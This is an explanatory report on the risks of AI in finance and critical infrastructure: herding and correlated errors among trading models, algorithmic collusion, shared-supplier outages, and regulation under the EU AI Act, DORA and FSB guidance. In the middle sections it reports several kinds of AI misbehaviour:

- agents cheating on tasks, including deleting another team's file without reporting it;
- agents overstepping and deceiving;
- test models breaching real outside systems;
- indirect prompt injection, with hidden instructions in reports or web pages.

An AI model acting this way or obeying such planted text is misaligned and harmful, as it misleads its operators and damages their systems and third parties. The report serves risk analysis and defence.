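Even ordinary credit-scoring models are hard to validate fully, because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If a model wrongly rejects market traders because their income is irregular, none of them appear in the lender's repayment data, and the error can go unnoticed for years. Lenders can test for this by lending to a small random sample of people the model would reject, but they will lose money on some of these loans.

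American lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons. With a simple points system, the lender can see which answers lost the most points. A complex model may respond to combinations, such as a short job history together with a recent move, and different explanation methods can then produce different reasons for the same refusal. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. But *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that AI scoring could approve more people from under-served groups while reducing defaults.

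### Why sensible decisions can cause a crash

A fire sale happens when firms have to sell quickly and their sales push prices down, forcing more sales. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of shares, funded by £20 million of its own capital and £80 million of borrowed money. Its risk model limits its holdings to five times its capital.

If the shares fall by 4%, the holdings are worth £96 million and the capital shrinks to £16 million. The fund may now hold only £80 million of shares, so it sells £16 million. Suppose every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. The effect then depends on how many funds use the same rule:

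| Identical funds | First round of sales | Further fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £16 million | 0.16% |
| 20 | £320 million | 3.2% |
| 50 | £800 million | 8% |

With 20 funds, the next round of sales shrinks to about £205 million and the selling dies down, but with 50 it grows to £1.28 billion and the price keeps collapsing. Every fund's model works as designed, so a reviewer who validated any one would find nothing wrong.

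The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated selling can trigger more selling. The SEC and the US futures regulator traced it to a fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to supply 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices fell by several per cent within minutes, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent.

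An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange interrupted the fall, and the market recovered most of its losses within about half an hour. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large seller contributed to the fall. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel. The fall required only programs that responded to each other faster than people could, not AI.

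### Do language models herd more than people?

Hansen and Lee tested four language models in an experiment that 32 finance professionals had done in an earlier study. Each participant received a private hint about whether an asset's value was high or low, saw the earlier trades, and then chose what to do. The models acted on their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hint because of earlier trades in up to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the trend instead of following it.

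These results suggest that language models could make bubbles less likely, but the models made very few rational decisions when the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad. The economist Haoyang Liu points out that almost everything an AI knows is public, so it's unclear what a private hint would correspond to in a real market. Another limitation is that the human results date from before 2009.

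In this experiment, herding means ignoring your own information to copy others. Fifty models that read the same news and reach the same conclusion aren't herding in that sense, but they will still sell together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and split each model's trading into a response to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and a residual that came from everything else, such as recent trends or analysts' opinions.

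If *N* models have residuals with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average residual is

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N*.

Adding more models reduces the variance of their average error, but only down to a floor. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for any number of them, so however many such models trade, their errors cancel out only about as well as those of two independent traders. More capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Sharing a supplier made no detectable difference, though with only 21 pairs of models the study could have missed a modest effect. Buying models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent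 ones.

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language models increased. The result reversed when every model received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

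That is a serious weakness, but the experiment doesn't show that people would resist the same false story, because random traders don't read commentary. The test was also extreme, because no trader had access to a second source. Ross and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly priced assets near their true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes found in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) that the models' rationality was limited in ways that resembled people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models behave very differently, and suggests that markets in earlier experiments may have looked calm because their traders were so alike. If that is right, forcing firms to use different models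 might not make markets calmer.

No study covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recorded how AI agents at different firms behave together in a live market, so the evidence on how they trade comes from laboratories and simulations.

### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Competitors who agree to keep prices high usually break the law. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices without any agreement. The researchers simulated two firms, each using a program to choose among 15 prices in every round. The programs received the prices from the previous round but couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

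Each program used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price after each possible previous round, and updated an entry whenever it tried that price:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round).

Here *α* controls how fast the program learns, and *δ* controls the weight it gives future profit. In the main example, the programs' profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

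This punishment makes the high price stable. Suppose two dealers each earn £10 a round at high prices and £6 at competitive ones. A dealer who undercuts the other might earn £15 once, a gain of £5. If the other dealer responds with low prices for three rounds, the dealer who undercut loses £4 a round, or £12 in total.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji later applied the idea to trading. In their simulations, programs that had information about an asset's value learned to trade less aggressively than they normally would under competition. They earned more as a result, and prices reflected their information less well. Hansen and Lee describe this as collusion, but Dou and colleagues found two different causes. In some markets, the programs learned to punish rivals that traded too much. In noisier conditions, a program might trade aggressively, lose money through bad luck and never trade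 that way again. If all the programs make this mistake, they all earn more, although none is responding to its rivals.

Critics doubt that pricing programs would often learn to collude in practice. Calvano's programs needed an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take ten days at one round a second but more than 2,000 years at one a day. Firms could shorten the learning period by training their programs in a simulator first, but their competitors' real programs might behave differently from the simulated ones. Collusion was also weaker with more firms, and with four, profits were about 56% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. John Asker and colleagues found that prices were close to competitive if the programs also learned from what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose.

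Language models may charge too much even when they aren't colluding, so a regulator can't treat a high price as evidence that they are. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded in a type of auction in which people reliably reach the competitive price. The two larger models ended up further from that price than the smallest one did.

The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted one. The margins took about a year to start rising, which fits the idea that the algorithms had to learn. Nobody has published comparable evidence from a financial market.

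### What each safeguard stops

Financial firms and exchanges already use several protections that don't depend on understanding a model:

| Safeguard | Faulty software at one firm | Many firms selling at once | Learned high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trade limits** block orders that are too large or too far from the market price | Very useful | Little use if each firm stays within its limits | No use |
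| **A kill switch** cancels a program's open orders and stops new ones | Useful if someone acts in time | Can remove buyers as well as sellers | Works only while the program is off |
| **A circuit breaker** pauses trading after a large price move | Useful only if the fault moves prices far enough | Gives people time to react | No use |
| **A stress test** estimates losses in an imagined crisis | Can show that a limit is too loose | Useful if it combines many firms' reactions | Not designed for this |

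Pre-trade limits would have prevented most of Knight's losses. But in the fire sale example, a £20 million limit would let every fund sell its £16 million, and the market would still collapse.

A kill switch at Knight Capital would have left the firm with all the shares it had already bought. During the 2010 flash crash, many automated trading firms paused their own systems when prices moved too fast. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market.

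In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, with another pause at 13% and an early close at 20%. A pause gives people time to discover that a headline is false, but it doesn't help a fund that will still have too much debt when trading resumes. The prospect of a pause can also make traders rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced similar pauses, known as circuit breakers, in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they halted the market twice.

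These index-wide pauses also miss problems in individual shares. At Knight, only 37 of the 154 affected shares moved by more than 10% while the firm was doing most of the trading in them. Even a 10% breaker on each share would probably have missed most of the faulty orders.

Stress tests are the most promising way to find firms whose models act alike. A supervisor could give 50 firms' trading models the same false headline and add up what they would sell. The test would have to use each firm's real model and instructions, because small changes in wording can alter what a language model does. The supervisor would also have to repeat the test when suppliers updated their models.

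Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring can't remove the risk from a model that many firms share. In their theory, adding more firms doesn't dilute that risk, and only limiting dependence on the shared model beforehand reduces it. But they assume that the worst actions are irreversible and that no reviewer can intercept them. Some financial actions can be undone, as they were after the flash crash, when exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The argument is more convincing for a bank that fails because its customers have already withdrawn their money.

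None of these safeguards catches high prices that dealers' programs have learned to charge, because nothing crashes and no order looks wrong. To find them, a regulator would have to compare dealers' prices with their costs over months and check whether the gap grew after the dealers adopted learning programs. Even then, competition law usually requires proof of an agreement, and programs that never communicated wouldn't have made one.

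### What financial supervisors now say

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from the world's main economies. On 15 October 2026 it published final guidance telling firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

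Approval triggers protect well against one agent making a huge mistake, but they help less when many agents act alike. If agents need approval only for sales above £1 million, 1,000 agents can each sell £900,000, for a total of £900 million, without approval.

The guidance isn't binding. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB didn't intend the practices in its June draft to be an international standard, or to address the risks of the most advanced AI models. GFMA (2026), a banking and markets lobby group, urged the FSB to keep its approach flexible and welcomed its acknowledgement that not adopting AI also carries risks. Supervisors may struggle to go further for now. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that many were still at an early stage of monitoring AI risks in October 2025.

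In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 a committee of MPs called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank's principles on model risk, which have applied to larger banks since May 2024, cover AI models.

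In May 2026, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. IOSCO had already called in its 2021 guidance for firms to test algorithms away from live markets before using them and to make senior managers responsible for them. Such testing would have been a good way to catch Knight's untested function, provided that someone remembered the function existed.

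The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would apply to all the financial institutions it regulates and cover both generative AI and agents. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much harm each use could do, and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. A Singaporean bank that let an agent trade bonds would have to list and assess it, whereas the American guidance on model risk lets the bank decide whether to do so.

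## What changes when operators use general-purpose AI from a few suppliers?

A Singaporean bank could list a bond-trading agent in its inventory, but it would struggle to assess the agent if it ran on a language model rented from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model that controls valves or detects pedestrians does one job, and its owner can freeze it and test it on that job. A general-purpose model attempts almost any task described in words, and it usually runs on the supplier's computers.

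Suppose a water company rents a general-purpose AI model to read inspection reports and photographs, decide which pumps need repair and book the work. The company can't examine the training data or the trained network, so it has to rely on its own tests and whatever the supplier publishes. The supplier can update the model or withdraw the version the company tested. Staff may also start using the model for jobs nobody assessed, such as checking whether a faulty pump is safe to restart.

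The text a model reads can also change its task, whereas a broken pressure sensor can only give a valve controller a false reading. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as an attack that uses instructions embedded in content an agent retrieves, such as a document or a web page. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the document as text, and it can mistake one for the other. For example, a dishonest contractor could hide a sentence in a report telling the agent to mark every pump as healthy.

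Attackers already try this on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The water company could limit the damage by having the model read each report and return only a pump number and a condition score from 1 to 5. Conventional software would then check both values and book the repair. A malicious report could still produce a false score, but it couldn't make the agent pay an invoice.

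### How dependable are the best models on easy questions?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four versions of the same task, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total, averaged 86%.

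If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the water company would probably find errors like these in testing. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and these errors are harder to catch. A model that reads a certain gauge correctly five times out of six has an 83% chance of passing a single test, but if it reads the gauge once a day, it will make a mistake about once a week.

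About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. These errors are a reason for caution when operators want a model to read gauges or count corroded bolts. Letting the model reason for longer didn't help much with images. Raising the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

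Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so error rates on ordinary work may be lower. They also tested models on single questions rather than as agents, which can ruin a long task with one early mistake. One person working alone without tools got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models. But people did best on images, where the models did worst, so a person who checks the gauge may catch mistakes that a second model would repeat.

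### Agents that take shortcuts

Agents can also cheat, which means appearing to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios that the AI security startup Gray Swan uses to test how often this happens, each with variants that it ran five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

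The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
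| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models range from 8% to 63%, so an operator can infer little about a model's behavior from its supplier. If a company moved its agent to a faster model from the same supplier, the agent could behave very differently.

These percentages come from test scenarios and may not match the rates in everyday work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). One older model, GPT-5.4, cheated in 14.1% of runs (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

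Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that handles 500 work orders a day would cheat on four of them a day on average. At the water company, it might close an order for a pump that nobody repaired, or silence an alarm by raising its limit. The company should judge repairs by something the agent can't alter, such as a flow meter, and deny the agent permission to change alarm limits.

Logs also help operators catch agents that misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an agent that hid all evidence of its actions would be unlikely to appear in such a catalogue. Operators should keep logs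 where the agent can't edit them and make sure someone reads them.

### What happened when test agents reached real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computers during security tests. The same partner built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

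Besides the connection, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points to motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

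In all these tests, the models had hacking tasks and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released models, so the results don't show how often a maintenance agent would misbehave. But they show that telling an agent it is in a simulation doesn't make it safe. If the water company let an agent practise on a copy of its pump controls, and a technician accidentally connected the copy to the real pumps, the agent might empty a reservoir as an experiment. The network has to prevent that, which is why the joint guidance on operational technology recommends one-way data links over two-way ones.

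Anthropic also didn't find an incident from January 2026 until more than six months later. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed another set in which the models had internet access, and the incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An operator that relies on its supplier to notice a problem could wait a long time.

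An attacker could also use hidden text, like the dishonest contractor's, to make an agent attack its own operator's systems. An agent with access to valuable systems is a target, much like an employee with the same access, so operators should give it only the permissions it needs for its current job.

### Why a second copy is a poor backup

The water company might have two copies of a model read every gauge, hoping that at least one will notice a dangerous reading. On the questions from Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 2.2% of the time on a single try. If two copies made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong on

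0.022 × 0.022 ≈ 0.0005

of the questions, or about one in 2,000.

But when Astra had four tries at each question, it got at least one right on only 97.9% of questions. All four tries failed on the other 2.1%, so two copies would both fail on at least that share, about one question in 48. The second copy removes almost none of the errors because these are common-cause failures, in which both copies fail on the same questions.

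A model from another supplier should help more, but its mistakes won't be independent either. When at least three of the 18 models failed within a group of four questions, the most-missed question accounted for 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a random question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Language models used for trading also tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies.

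### How one faulty update can stop thousands of organisations

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to systems. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, so the disruption lasted for days.

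The way the fault spread is relevant to rented AI, although the software contained no language model. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program so that others would find any bugs first. This didn't protect them, because the faulty file was a different kind of update that went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. A water company needs the same control over its AI supplier's updates, so that it can keep the old model running while it tests the new one.

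AI services have also had outages. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's processors from the network, which disrupted ChatGPT and its developer services for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for a large share of websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users, so a company that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

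Shared infrastructure like this makes backups less effective. If two AI services are each down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, and their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from failures at a network company that both use, they will be down together for more than four hours.

An outage also forces people to take over without warning. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. A company that has given its maintenance planners other jobs no longer has people who can take control in time.

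### Are large suppliers still the safer choice?

A shared supplier can reduce total downtime but make outages hit every company at once. Large suppliers can argue that they employ more engineers than any water company and have more spare computers. Suppose 200 water companies each run their own system, which is down for 40 hours a year, and all switch to a supplier whose service is down for eight. Total downtime would fall from 8,000 hours to 1,600, but all 200 would go down together, so none would have staff to spare. With separate systems, only about one company is down at any moment, and its neighbours can lend staff.

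The supplier with less downtime is clearly better for work that can wait until tomorrow, such as ranking pump repairs. For urgent work, the operator needs a simpler method that runs without the supplier. This could be a printed priority list or a conventional program on the operator's own computers, as long as staff practise using it.

The company could also run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained network for anyone to download. It would then control the updates and wouldn't depend on a supplier's servers. But InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests. Such a model might spare the company a supplier's outages but be more likely to close a repair order when the repair hasn't been done. If many operators downloaded the same model, they would also share its errors.

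### What the Carnegie researchers propose

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

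AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that provide these increasingly depend on AI. For example, a grid operator might plan to use a rented model to help restore power after a blackout, but the blackout could cut its connection to the model. As AI replaces workers, there will also be fewer people able to step in when it is unavailable.

They recommend that companies and federal and state governments apply established practices for managing risky technology while operators are still installing AI, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the infrastructure that AI runs on, so that one failure doesn't spread. Mapping seems the natural place to start, since an operator has to ask both suppliers to find out whether its main service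 and its backup share a network company.

A related proposal would have the US government designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure, with the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) attributes the idea to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Designation would give AI companies access to federal security help. However, the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy and might not want CISA to lead.

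### How financial regulators oversee shared suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Leaving an AI supplier can be difficult even with a plan, because instructions and tests written for one model may not work well with another.

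DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical. They can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and impose financial penalties on any that refuse to cooperate. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank would therefore have a supervised supplier if it used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, but not if it went directly to OpenAI.

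Britain's regime for critical third parties also began in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then report serious incidents to regulators and test how it would cope with disruption. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury hadn't yet designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

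Both regimes cover only finance, so they wouldn't help the water company. They also deal mainly with disruption and security. If an update made a bank's model misread one loan document in 50 instead of one in 500, the service would stay online, and the supplier might not have to report anything.

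## Which laws and standards apply across sectors, and what do they leave out?

A single law for all AI could cover the language models rented by both a water company and a bank. Alternatively, each sector's regulator could write its own rules.

The strongest argument for a single law is that AI causes similar problems in every sector. A valve controller and a pedestrian detector can both get worse as conditions drift from their training data, and one supplier may sell the same model to a bank, a railway and a water company. If each regulator had to learn on its own how to assess that model, smaller ones might never manage it. A general law can also cover uses that no sector regulator has thought of.

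The best argument for sector rules is that what makes a system safe depends on the machine. Requiring that a person be able to switch off the AI makes sense for a robot arm, but less so for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. An aviation regulator also knows what happens when a landing system fails, so a second authority may add little besides paperwork. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, favours the sector-by-sector approach, according to MeriTalk.

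A sector regulator is better placed to decide how much error a landing system can tolerate, while a general law is better for making a model's supplier share its test results with every customer. The European Union has tried to combine the two approaches but found it hard to agree on how to divide them. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a dispute in April 2026 over the list of products already covered by EU safety laws delayed a deal on amending the AI Act.

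### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the two institutions approved in June 2026. Most of its safety duties apply only to "high-risk" AI. A system that helps run equipment can become high-risk in two ways:

- It is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that deliver electricity, gas, heat or water.
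- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment. Lifts and pressure equipment are examples of these products.

The amended Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

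The lists leave out some systems from earlier examples. An AI like the one at the Kawasaki refinery wouldn't qualify as infrastructure, because the first list doesn't include oil. AI that protects a pressure vessel could still qualify as part of a product, but neither route covers a bank's trading software.

The first route also covers only operators that their government has designated as "critical entities", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. If a designated grid company and an undesignated battery company used the same AI, only the grid company's system would be high-risk, even though thousands of batteries charging at once could also disturb the grid.

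### What the Act requires

Suppose an AI in a European control room disconnects some customers when it detects that the grid is about to collapse. The company that develops the AI, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. The table shows what these duties would involve and where they might fall short.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
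| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the system and repeat this throughout its life | The provider judges which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Data | Use relevant data that represents the grid well | Real collapses are rare, so most examples may come from a simulator |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | The minimum storage period is generally six months, and some faults take longer to find |
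| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely | The grid may collapse before anyone can react |
| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and plan for faults | The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate |

As the deployer, the grid company must follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system, monitor it, and keep the logs that the company controls.

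These duties would make it harder to sell a system with no records or fallback, but meeting them doesn't show that a system rarely fails. A safety integrity level at least gives engineers a numerical target for how rarely a system should fail.

Providers of infrastructure AI can assess their own compliance. Among the uses the Act lists separately from products, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. A substantial change requires a new assessment, which the grid controller's provider would also do itself. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

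If the water company used a rented general-purpose chatbot to judge whether a faulty pump was safe to restart, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the table. The chatbot's original supplier would normally have to help by sharing documents and known weaknesses. But under the amended Act, a supplier avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on information and access, but a small water company would have little power to negotiate good terms.

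### A grid controller, a forecast and a car

A grid controller that disconnects customers seems clearly high-risk under the EU AI Act if its operator is a critical entity, because its purpose is to protect the grid. A controller that adjusts voltages every few minutes to save energy is harder to classify, because it isn't meant to protect the grid but a bad setting could cause a blackout. The Act's amended definition covers AI whose failure would endanger people. However, the preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, that could exclude AI the grid can't run without, which may be the most dangerous kind. The binding articles should outweigh the preamble, but a court may have to settle the question.

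A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will use, and staff decide how to act on the prediction. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) includes examples for each kind of infrastructure. The Commission doesn't classify load forecasts as high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances every 15 minutes from the high-risk category. It accepts that a faulty one could affect grid stability, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm too indirect.

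That is reasonable if the operator keeps enough reserve. A reserve of 1,000 megawatts covers the error if the forecast is 600 megawatts too low. If the operator trusts the AI enough to cut the reserve to 500, the same error leaves it 100 megawatts short. The forecast would still be advice, but the grid would depend on it much more. A classification based on the software's purpose could miss this change.

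The draft also classifies AI that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. The alarm software that failed in Ohio in 2003 could plausibly fit either description. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the final wording of the amendments, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version yet.

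**The car** is largely outside the Act. Even if its pedestrian detector is a high-risk system, the duties in the table don't apply directly. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules for automated vehicles. The Commission could copy the logging duty, for example, or decide that the car's existing data recorder is enough. The Commission last amended its rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026, before this obligation took effect in July.

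Leaving cars to vehicle law makes sense because the EU's approval rules already cover the whole car. Aircraft, trains and marine equipment have similar arrangements. The June amendments added machinery, with a firmer obligation on the Commission, which must write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### Late standards and a long delay

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

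The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and neither were many national authorities. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Without standards, a provider would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and national authorities might disagree.

The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. It isn't specific to any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard. It became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard can help a company organise its testing, but it doesn't specify how often a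 grid controller may fail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects of standards still in development.

To speed up the work, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on some drafts if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will address consultation comments in the next version. If a grid engineer points out a serious gap, companies may therefore use the flawed version for some time. A complaint to the European Ombudsman also questioned how open the process is and how varied its experts are.

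Supporters of the delay argue that duties without standards or assessors would cost companies a lot and might not make anyone safer. Opponents, including civil society groups that have called for full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), don't want the EU to weaken the Act further. The supporters have a good point about the standards, but the amendments also exempt systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells one grid controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A grid company that uses one for 15 years might never have to replace it with a compliant system. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

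The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to improve their products. Retraining a network to fix a fault might count as a significant design change, which would subject the system to all the new duties. This would not happen if the exemption ended on a fixed date for every system, as it does for public authorities.

### What binds anyone in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, but its standards institute, NIST, is writing a voluntary guide to AI in critical infrastructure. The guide will be a "profile" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, meaning a version adapted to a particular setting. Organisations that follow the framework set responsibilities, understand how they will use an AI system, measure its risks and manage them. The profile, which Sheh and Stanley proposed in April 2026, would cover office computers as well as the systems that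 control physical equipment.

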